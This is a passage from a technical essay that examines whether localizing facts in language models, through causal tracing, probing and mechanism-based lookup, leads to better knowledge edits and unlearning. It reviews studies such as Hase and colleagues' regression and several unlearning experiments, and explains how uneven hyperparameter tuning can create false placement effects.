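The original mechanism may not matter to someone choosing where to edit. If random heads work as well as the located ones after optimization, locating heads has brought no benefit. But the original steering method only adds a constant vector to each affected layer, without gradient training of the model, and the located heads work much better with it. Someone who will only use that method should choose the located heads. The claim should then be only that probing finds good heads for this kind of steering, not that it finds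 the best heads to edit.

### A trained edit that still favoured located heads

Training the edit does not always remove the placement effect. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) selected about 3 percent of a model's heads and trained a constant vector to add to each one's output. They chose the heads in several ways, including at random and with Li and colleagues' probing method. In their own method, they first trained scaling factors on every head and kept the heads whose factors changed most. The table shows percent correct, averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B.

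| Task | Random heads | Probed heads | LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE, reasoning from an altered fact | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR, working out family relationships | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Average | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Probed heads beat random ones by 4.8 points on TruthfulQA and 4.4 on MQuAKE, but did worse than random ones on CLUTRR in all three models. The TruthfulQA result comes from multiple choice, where Wang and Veitch also found an advantage, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to. The edit was also weaker, a constant vector that can't adjust its strength from token to token, so the choice of head may matter more.

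Yin and colleagues also tried heads selected for another task. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, these heads did worse than heads selected for the task itself, by up to ten points on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that the selection found something specific to each task, not just heads that are easy to train.

The size of the advantage over random heads is less certain. On TruthfulQA, LoFiT heads beat random ones by 11.5 points in Llama 2-7B, but by 5.3 and 2.4 points in the other two models. Yin and colleagues tuned the learning rate by grid search and list one rate for each combination of model, task and number of heads. If they found that rate using LoFiT heads, it may have suited the random heads less well. LoFiT also uses an extra round of training to select the heads, so a fair comparison could give the random arm the same computing time for further tuning.

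### How a shared learning rate creates a false effect

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate depends on what is being trained, so using the same rate for every arm can make the comparison unfair. In the invented example below, each number is an edit's score on held-out facts.

| Learning rate | Targeted | Random | Apparent placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|
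| 0.0001 | 61 | 48 | +13 |
| 0.0003 | 72 | 60 | +12 |
| 0.001 | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| 0.003 | 40 | 63 | −23 |

A researcher who tunes the rate on the targeted arm will choose 0.0003. Using that rate for the random arm too gives a placement effect of 12 points, but the effect is zero when each arm uses its own best rate, because both then reach 72. If the researcher had tuned the random arm instead, the shared rate would have been 0.001 and localization would have looked slightly harmful.

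Comparisons of fine-tuning methods have gone wrong in this way. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA with variants such as LoRA-GA, which starts from different adapter weights. At a learning rate of one millionth, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA's first gradients were about 100 times as large, so it could learn at a rate that was too low for ordinary LoRA. With each method at its best learning rate, ordinary LoRA scored higher than most of the variants.

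Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found the same pattern when they tuned ten LoRA methods separately. In one experiment the best rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but the best scores all lay within 0.84 percentage points. Of 64 earlier papers that they checked, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. They explain the differences with a rule from classical learning theory:

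best learning rate ∝ 1/λ

where λ is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Freezing weights removes directions in which the loss can curve, so it can lower λ but never raise it. A small target set will therefore often tolerate a higher rate than the whole model. Wang and Veitch's settings fit this: they used 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for one. Two sets of equal size can also differ in λ, so matching on size doesn't guarantee that one rate will suit both. The rule assumes a simpler optimizer than most researchers use, so it can suggest where to start a sweep but can't replace one.

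Other settings can matter as much as the learning rate. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts with two methods, FT-M and AdaLoRA. When they trained on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next, FT-M succeeded on 75.3 percent of facts and AdaLoRA on 3.8 percent. When they instead made repeated passes through the whole list, FT-M succeeded on 99.7 percent and AdaLoRA on 90.5 percent. Changing the order of training reduced the gap between the methods from 71.5 points to 9.2.

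### Equal budgets and separate settings

Every arm should therefore get the same search for good settings, and may end up with different ones. If c is a combination of settings, the value of a target set S becomes

V(S) = V_test(S, c*), where c* is the combination with the highest V_tune(S, c)

V_tune is measured on facts reserved for tuning, and V_test on different facts. In practice, this means:

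1. Before the experiment, fix the candidate learning rates, training lengths and edit strengths, and allow every arm the same number of trials.
2. Choose each arm's settings on the tuning facts only.
3. If an arm does best at the highest or lowest candidate rate, extend the range for all arms, since its real peak may lie outside.
4. Report the chosen settings and the full sweep for each arm, so that readers can see whether an arm was still improving.
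5. Run the comparison with both a cheap edit and one optimized for each target set.

Without separate facts for tuning, an arm could score higher just by having more trials. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six equally good settings will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. An arm with six trials would then beat an arm with one trial by that amount, even if their edits were equally good.

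This tuning is manageable. The smallest design described earlier needed 700 edits, and testing six learning rates for each of its three edited arms (targeted, random and simple-rule) on 20 further facts adds 360 edits. The random arm then uses one rate for all its sets, which may disadvantage it slightly if the random sets vary more than the located sets do. If there are only a few random sets, the researcher can tune each one separately.

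The optimized edit also needs a limit on training, or every arm may reach the maximum score. The researcher can record results after, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 training steps, with the learning rate tuned for each length. If the located set reaches a given score in 30 steps and random sets need 300, localization has reduced the training needed, even if the final scores are equal. The researcher must then weigh that reduction against the work of finding the location.

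If editing the located set beats untargeted editing with the simple edit but only matches it with the optimized one, as in the truthfulness experiment, localization is useful only to people who will use the simple edit. An advantage with both edits is much harder to attribute to the editing method. If the advantage appears only with the optimized edit, the simple edit was probably too crude to exploit a good location, and researchers who tested only that edit would have wrongly dismissed localization.

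## Does stronger localization predict a better edit?

Most localization methods score every part of a model, which allows a finer test than the earlier comparisons between target sets. Investigators can measure how strongly each fact localizes to each layer, edit the fact at each layer in turn, and check whether edits work better where localization is stronger. This is similar to a dose-response study, which tests whether larger doses of a drug have larger effects. Hase and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, and much of the later debate about localized editing has been a response to their result.

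### One score for every fact and layer

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time. For each layer, they took the largest tracing effect at any token and divided it by the total drop in probability that the noise caused.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Their main outcome was

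rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the model's probability for the false answer on the edited prompt. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 (p < 0.001), so facts that traced strongly to layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

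To analyse all the layers together, they used linear regression. A reader can repeat the analysis as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for every combination of fact and layer. With 652 facts and nine layers, it has 5,868 rows. Each row holds the layer, the tracing effect and the rewrite score.
2. Fit three models to the table:
   - layer only: score = a(layer)
   - tracing only: score = a + b × tracing effect
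   - both: score = a(layer) + b(layer) × tracing effect
3. For each model, compute R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the overall mean).
4. Subtract the layer-only R² from the R² for both. The difference is what tracing adds once the layer is known.

The layer is a categorical variable, so the layer-only model predicts the average score at each layer. The combined model gives each layer its own slope for tracing, so tracing can matter more at some layers than at others. R² was 0.947 for the layer alone, 0.016 for tracing alone and 0.948 for both. Adding tracing to the layer explained only an extra 0.1 percent of the variance.

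The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset called ZSRE, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. Hase and colleagues also considered whether most facts are spread across so many layers that editing any layer would change part of them. They repeated the regression on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and adding tracing raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

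### Five editing problems

Causal tracing restores a true answer, whereas the edits inserted a false one, so this difference in task might explain the mismatch. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing problems. They used ROME; MEMIT, which spread the edit over five layers; and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent ones, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table illustrates the problems with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and shows how many more percentage points of the variance in rewrite score were explained when tracing was added to the layer-only model.

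| Problem | Aim of the edit | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the noised prompt produced | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
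| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noised | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tracing added at most 0.3 points when the task was to erase a fact, even though knowing where a model stores a fact should help with erasing it. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restored, also made little difference.

The exception was Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Fact Amplification has the same target, but tracing added less there, so the choice of target can't explain the exception. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noised input, which makes Fact Forcing the closest match to causal tracing. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since people don't need models to answer questions whose subject has been noised.

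The added percentage points understate the relationship for five-layer fine-tuning. The layer alone explained 63.4 percent of the variance, and tracing explained another 3.2 points, or about 9 percent of the remaining 36.6. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 within layers. For ordinary ROME edits, the same calculation gives about 2 percent of the remaining variance.

### Where information is carried and where to intervene

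Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at the located part does not show that edits work better in proportion to the strength of the localization, that editing this part is necessary, or that it is the best part to edit. Their regression tests the first of these claims.

Hase and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the place where a model carries a fact during a run need not be the best place to intervene. In GPT-J, many facts traced most strongly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layers 4 to 9 still changed them. A large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

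They also point out a problem with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it is surprising that a fact can enter the residual stream at almost any depth and still come out correctly.

An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, suggests how an edit might override a fact without replacing it. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Its early appearance fits an edit that adds a new route to an answer, though a single fact can't establish a general pattern.

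*Lagged Coupling* (2026) uses probes to separate the same two questions. It reports that representations become readable before they become causal, so a probe can find information along a direction even when pushing the activations in that direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. Stronger pushes didn't help in those cases, so weak pushes don't explain the failure.

Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject as the place where ROME works best. Hase and colleagues accept this as a contribution, but note that the evidence is again an average and that a regression on individual facts would be stronger evidence.

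### How much was left to predict

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. This was partly due to tuning. Hase and colleagues chose settings that capped scores at layer 6 at 99 percent, because the methods could easily go higher.

Such scores produce a ceiling effect. When nearly every edit succeeds, the rewrite score doesn't show whether some locations needed less optimization than others. Tracing could have predicted which edits were easy without predicting which ones succeeded.

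The ceiling also changes what the R² of 0.947 for the layer means. The layer-only model had a root-mean-square error of 0.073 and left 5.3 percent of the variance unexplained, so the total variance was about 0.073²/0.053 = 0.10. Now suppose that edits scored 0.98 at eight of the layers and zero at layer 28. The variance from this difference alone would be

(1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98² = 0.095

or about 95 percent of the total. The failure of the last layer could therefore account for practically the whole layer effect. Among the other eight layers, the choice may have made hardly any difference to the rewrite score. The regression shows that an editor should avoid layer 28, which is much less than the headline comparison between layer and tracing suggests. Rerunning it without that layer would show how much of the layer effect survives.

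Other scores left more to predict. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how little the edit changes the false answer's probability for similar subjects, and equals 1 if nothing changes. For ordinary ROME edits, the percentages of variance explained were:

| Outcome | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
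| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The layer left 72 percent of the variance in paraphrase scores unexplained, and tracing explained only 2.4 of those 72 percentage points. For the average of the three scores, adding tracing reduces the root-mean-square error from 13.3 points out of 100 to about 13.1. Across all the editing problems and methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 2.7 percentage points of variance for paraphrases or 2.0 for neighbouring subjects. The ceiling therefore can't explain the whole negative result. But the neighbourhood score is weak evidence by itself, because an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score.

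R² also doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so the extra 2.4 points for paraphrases could mean that strongly traced facts generalized better or worse. Hase and colleagues found a somewhat negative relationship between tracing strength and the average of the three scores at most layers, so preferring facts or layers with strong tracing would not have improved the edits.

The model's confidence might explain some of this. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that, in all four models it traced, the tracing effect was largest for the third of facts that the model was surest of. Those facts may also be harder to overwrite. Researchers can't assign tracing effects to facts the way they assign doses in a drug trial, so confidence could raise the tracing effect and lower the edit score even if tracing did identify good locations.

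Adding a separate intercept for each fact would remove such differences:

score = a(layer) + c(fact) + b × tracing effect

The slope b then shows whether a given fact edits better at layers where it traces unusually strongly, which is what an editor needs to know. The researcher should also weaken the edit until scores at a typical layer are about 50 percent, so that scores have room to rise and fall.

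### A layer for each fact, or one layer for all

In the combined regression, the layer term absorbs anything that is true of all facts at that layer. If tracing correctly showed that facts in general are best edited at layer 6, the regression would attribute that effect to the layer rather than to tracing. The result therefore counts against tracing each fact separately, but does not rule out using averaged tracing to choose one default layer.

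Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer to measure an upper limit on the gain from choosing a layer for each fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2-7B and Gemma 3 12B with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, and scored the share of the new answer's tokens that the model then predicted correctly. They compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that scored best over the whole dataset.

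On ZSRE and CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact gained at most 2.3 points over the best fixed layer. In Gemma 3 on CounterFact, both scored 100 percent. These gains are the most that any localization method could have added to the score by choosing a single layer per fact. The gain was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical statements, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma 3. A dataset like WikiBio would be a better place to repeat the regression.

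Datta and colleagues also compared ways of choosing one layer for the whole model. Their own method, labeled "gradient rule" in the table, computes each layer's gradients for the loss on the old answer and the loss on the new answer, then picks the layer where the two gradients are largest and most aligned. The figures are unweighted averages of four percentages on ZSRE: success on the edited question, success on rephrasings, success on questions needing one further step of reasoning, and stability on unrelated questions.

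| Model | Random layers | Layer from averaged tracing | Layer from gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72.4 | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

Averaged tracing beat random layers in all three models, which is evidence of a positive placement effect. But the random figure is the mean of only three layers per model, so one very poor layer could account for much of the gap. On rephrased questions in Gemma 3, the traced layer scored 70.4 percent, below the random layers' average of 76.9 percent.

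Tracing compares less well with other ways of choosing a layer to edit. On ZSRE, the gradient rule scored higher than tracing in every model and ran about 30 to 60 times faster than editing at every layer to see which worked best. Tracing sometimes took as long as that exhaustive search, and in those cases an editor has little reason to use it. On WikiBio, edits at the layers it chose scored 68.9 percent in GPT-2 XL and 68.2 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 82.6 and 85.4 percent at the best fixed layers.

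Agreement between averages can also vary from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares average tracing effects with average edit success across the layers of two models of seven and eight billion parameters, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits succeeded over a much wider range of layers. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so a flaw specific to tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two smooth curves that fall with depth will correlate strongly. It also can't show whether localization predicts edit success for individual facts, since the tracing and the editing used different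 ones.

Tracing may be too unstable to guide the choice for a single fact. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layers 12, 16 and 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle gave layers 14 and 18. Noise in a predictor weakens its correlation with other variables. If only a quarter of the variance in tracing effects were stable across wordings, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. A few chosen examples can't establish how stable tracing is, but a researcher could measure it by tracing every fact in several wordings, then use each fact's average effect in the regression.

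### Newer models and better predictors

GPT-J dates from 2021, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger models, other kinds of knowledge or other localization methods. Datta and colleagues cite Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis as confirming the result in additional models. The experiments by Datta and colleagues and those on masked diffusion models are newer, but they measure averages and upper limits and don't repeat the regression on individual facts. The fact-by-fact evidence is therefore strongest for small, old models.

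Two studies of unlearning differ on whether better localization improves edits. Lee and colleagues found no significant benefit from training the exact value vectors in which they had stored the target facts, so inaccurate localization can't be the only problem. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports better edits from localizing the mechanism behind a capability, which is not the same target that causal tracing finds.

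A small trial intervention may be a better guide than any of these localizations. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares ways of forecasting whether an intervention will change what it should without damaging neighbouring knowledge. Localization scores added little, whereas the model's response to a weak version of the intervention was by far the best predictor of its response at other strengths. This is unsurprising, because the trial directly measures the effect of intervening. For weight edits, the equivalent would be to try a brief, weak edit at several layers, then make a full edit at the layer that responded best. This still needs testing, since the layer that responds fastest to a weak edit may not give the best result after a full one.

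*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localized editing with imitation training for correcting the failures of AI agents, using models from five families. No low-compute measurement made before training predicted which method would work better. In one model, the better method changed with the random seed, which a score computed once from the original weights cannot predict.

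## Choosing outcomes on which good targeting could show

Success on the edited prompt rarely differs much between the arms of an experiment, because each arm is trained to give exactly that answer to that prompt. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to give new answers to 16 CounterFact questions. They fine-tuned a different set of located components in each of two arms, and the whole model in a third. At the learning rate chosen for each arm, the model gave the new answer at least 99.9 percent of the time and almost never gave the old one.

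A model can score perfectly on the edited prompt even if the edit is shallow. It may answer "golf" after one particular sentence about an athlete yet still choose "basketball" from a list of four sports. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) warns that edits can look more successful than they are. The score is therefore useful mainly for identifying failed edits. If an arm still gives the old answer to the edited prompt, its low collateral damage means little.

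### Outcomes beyond the edited prompt

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Ask the edited question in other words | The wording may stay close to the edited prompt |
| Other question formats | Offer the old answer, the new one and some wrong ones as multiple choice | The edit may have damaged the model's handling of the format |
| Neighbouring facts | Ask about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone | An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score |
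| General ability | Use a broad exam such as MMLU, or perplexity on ordinary text | A broad test can miss damage to a few facts |
| Knowledge readable inside the model | Train probes on untouched facts and apply them to the edited ones | A probe may read information that the model no longer uses |
| Relearning | Retrain briefly on half of the removed facts and test the other half | One half may give away the other |

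General ability and neighbouring facts need separate tests. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that unwanted forgetting in image classifiers occurs mainly in examples close to the ones removed, and a broad exam would contain few of those. A general measure may also reflect the fact that an edit was restricted rather than where it was placed, as perplexity did in the BoolQ experiment by Seth and colleagues.

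Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that behavioural tests of unlearning are not enough, and recommend examining the model's parameters as well. They found that unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed them while the model ran.

For unlearning, a score of zero is not always the goal. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh et al., 2024) counts unlearning as successful if the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. A model that had never learned an athlete's sport would pick it from four options about a quarter of the time. A score far below 25 percent suggests that the edited model still recognizes the right answer and avoids it.

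Researchers can also test an outcome measure before they use it to compare arms. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes two checks:

- Faithfulness: train some models with the target knowledge and some without it, then see how well the measure tells the two groups apart.
- Robustness: see whether the apparent forgetting survives harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision, and whether the knowledge returns faster in relearning than it would in a model that never had it.

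A measure can pass one check and do badly on the other. When *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied both checks to 13 measures for models that take images and text, fill-in-the-blank and classification questions were robust but relatively poor at telling the two groups apart. An experimenter who relied on these questions could find a tie between arms whose remaining knowledge differed.

### Localizing by output or by mechanism

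Causal tracing and attribution patching both score a component by its effect on the model's final output. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing and suspect that it identifies the wrong stage of factual recall. Earlier interpretability research on how models recall athletes' sports found two main stages. In the first, which Guo and colleagues call fact lookup, MLP blocks in the early layers add the sport to the residual stream as the model processes the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

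An edit to the extraction stage could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the old sport in the residual stream, where other kinds of questions could still draw on it. An edit to the lookup stage should keep the old sport from entering the stream. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports a related result, that training only the last two layers led to poor unlearning even though gradients there were large.

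Guo and colleagues located fact lookup partly by hand. For sports, they trained probes on each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for those facts they used path patching, which alters the signal along a single connection:

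1. They patched the direct path from each head and MLP block to the output. Components with a large direct effect made up the extraction mechanism.
2. They patched the paths from each MLP block into that mechanism. The blocks that most changed the model's preference for the correct answer became the fact-lookup set.

The methods chose quite different weights. For 16 CounterFact facts, the set from attribution patching contained 60 percent of the extraction MLP weights but only 9 percent of the fact-lookup weights. The set from causal tracing contained 30 percent of the extraction weights and 36 percent of the fact-lookup weights.

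The four untargeted arms were Random (components of any type), Random-MLPs, All-MLPs and Nonlocalized (the whole model). Both random arms had about as many trainable weights as the located sets.

Guo and colleagues used these arms on 1,567 athletes from three sports and on CounterFact. In one athlete task they reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two sports, and in another they changed every player of one sport to golf. On CounterFact they replaced 16 or 64 answers at once, or 64 in four successive batches. The training objective rewarded the new answers and had two more terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text.

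### Where the arms separated

The largest gap appeared when the question format changed. After edits to 16 or 64 athletes, models in the fact-lookup arm chose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models in the arms of the main comparison, which included causal tracing and full-parameter training. The fact-lookup arm also had the best multiple-choice results of all the arms in every editing task, though its lead was small on some tasks.

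The relearning results support localization less than they first appear to. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the old answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after fact-lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would give about 33 percent, so most of the false answers remained in the fact-lookup arm. But Guo and colleagues describe all four untargeted arms as competitive with the fact-lookup arm. The 43-point gap is therefore a difference between two kinds of localization, not between targeted and untargeted editing. It is stronger evidence that causal tracing chose a poor place to edit than that fact lookup chose an unusually good one.

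On several other outcomes the arms tied or nearly tied:

- When every player of one sport became a golfer, most arms performed about equally well. Relearning restored 100 percent of the old answers in every arm, because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can easily infer the sport of the rest.
- For CounterFact, no arm regained more than 7 percent, so the relearning test was too weak to separate them.
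- The fact-lookup arm did slightly less damage to neighbouring CounterFact facts. It also generalized best to paraphrases, except in the batched task, where the Random arm was at least as good.
- In a separate experiment that switched weights off instead of retraining them, the arms did not differ significantly on paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

A second question format is most clearly useful in another task, where the goal was to make the models forget which sport each basketball player plays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

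| Arm | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All-MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Nonlocalized | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Four arms scored almost exactly zero on the original prompt but ranged from 11.0 to 76.7 percent on multiple choice. The Random arm fails the entry check because it still gave the right answer 95.2 percent of the time on the prompt used for training. It trails fact lookup by 71 points on multiple choice, but that comparison is between a completed edit and one that barely happened.

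All-MLPs is a better comparison, and that simple rule achieved most of the reduction. Its result is also the closest to the 25 percent expected from a model that doesn't know the answer. The fact-lookup arm's 11.0 percent is better if the aim is to stop the model from ever choosing basketball, but not clearly better if the aim is to remove the knowledge. A model that doesn't know the answer might still choose some of the four sports more often than others, so a model trained without the basketball facts would give a more reliable reference than 25 percent.

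Guo and colleagues also used probes to test whether the old sport could still be decoded from the edited models' activations. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy was almost perfect after output-traced edits and lowest after fact-lookup edits. This is weak evidence for better placement, because changing a late layer cannot alter activations in earlier ones. They had also chosen the fact-lookup layers with the same kind of probe, so the outcome favours that arm by construction. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the untargeted arms did about as well as the fact-lookup arm.

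Uneven tuning is another concern. Guo and colleagues tried six learning rates for the fact-lookup, causal-tracing and full-parameter arms, and sensibly chose among them without using the robustness tests. They then reused causal tracing's rate for Random and fact lookup's rate for Random-MLPs. The best rates for causal tracing and fact lookup sometimes differed by a factor of five, so a random set could easily have needed a different one. Poor tuning can't explain fact lookup's lead over full-parameter training, however, because full-parameter training had its own sweep.

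### Comparing arms at equal forgetting

An edit that removes more of the target knowledge usually also does more damage to the rest of the model. Comparing two finished models therefore doesn't separate the effect of where each edit was made from the effect of how strong it was. The biology unlearning experiment by Chen and colleagues had this problem.

In an invented example, a researcher trains two arms for the same number of steps. The targeted arm ends with 90 percent forgetting and 70 percent retention, and the random arm with 70 percent forgetting and 88 percent retention. The random arm seems to do much less damage. The researcher then saves a weaker version of the targeted edit, trains the random arm for longer, and compares the two at matched levels of forgetting:

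| Forgetting | Retention, targeted | Retention, random | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| 70 | 92 | 88 | +4 |
| 90 | 70 | 78 | −8 |

At 70 percent forgetting, the order reverses and the targeted arm is 4 points ahead. At 90 percent, the random arm is ahead again. The targeted edit is therefore the better choice for someone who needs moderate forgetting, but not for someone who needs nearly complete forgetting.

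The area under the curve summarizes all levels in one number. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average retention of 87.5 for the targeted arm and 87.0 for the random one. These averages are close even though the curves differ by 4 points in one direction and 8 in the other, so the researcher should show the curves as well as the area.

Training every arm to many different strengths is expensive. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, weaken a finished edit by mixing its weights with the original ones:

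θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_edited

The mixing weight α runs from 0 (the unedited model) to 1 (the full edit). The researcher lowers α in each arm until retention reaches a chosen level, then compares forgetting across arms. Mixing can't strengthen an edit, so an arm whose full edit causes too little forgetting needs more training first.

Their measure of both forgetting and retention is extraction strength. If y is an answer of |y| tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that the model needs in order to complete the rest exactly, then

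extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

Wang and colleagues compared measures before and after four kinds of attack, including relearning and prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge. Extraction strength gave the most consistent ordering of models overall. On this measure, a model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete it scores 0.7.

They used it to compare gradient ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable than they were originally. Before mixing, gradient ascent removed more of the target data, while NPO retained more of the rest. After mixing, the result depended on the task. When the task was to make Llama 2-7B forget 10 percent of a dataset, NPO was better on both counts, with extraction strengths of 0.37 on the target data and 0.78 on the rest, compared with 0.49 and 0.70 for gradient ascent.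 When the task was to make it forget only 1 percent, gradient ascent was better on both.

To summarize the results in a few numbers, a researcher can report forgetting at several fixed levels of retention, as *GRU* (2025) does at 85, 90 and 95 percent. Forgetting at one of those levels can serve as the primary outcome if the researcher specifies the level before running the experiment.

### Unlearning in a region that did not store the facts

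Lee and colleagues compared arms along the whole trade-off curve. Besides testing existing localization methods, they asked whether perfect localization would help, using Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo 2-7B. Their data were the 4,000 questions and answers of TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, with 10 percent to forget and 90 percent to keep. They assigned the regions as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the facts to keep.
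2. They drew 10 percent of the model's value vectors at random and trained only those on the facts to forget. This became the storage region.
3. They drew another 10 percent from the remaining vectors as the random region.
4. Starting from the same model, they unlearned the facts once in the storage region and once in the random region.

The main outcome was the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, both based on extraction strength. A larger area is better. Each curve was traced by mixing weights in steps of 0.05. The experiments used five random seeds and four unlearning objectives: NPO; a weighted form of gradient ascent; DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know"; and RMU, which pushes activations on the target text towards a random direction.

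| Objective | Llama, storage | Llama, random | OLMo, storage | OLMo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storage region was ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in four, and every p-value was above 0.3. The average over all eight differs by less than 0.001 between the regions. Given the reported variation between seeds, the uncertainty in that difference is roughly 0.01 either way if the comparisons are independent, so an advantage much larger than 0.01 is unlikely. By comparison, the choice of objective changed the area by up to 0.2.

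Their other outcome was "forget quality", measured when the model retained 95 percent of its original general performance. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test of whether the model differs from one that never saw the target facts, so values near zero are best. The regions tied again, but all the averages lay between −8.6 and −14.3. Neither region came close to complete forgetting at that level of retention, so this tie is weaker evidence.

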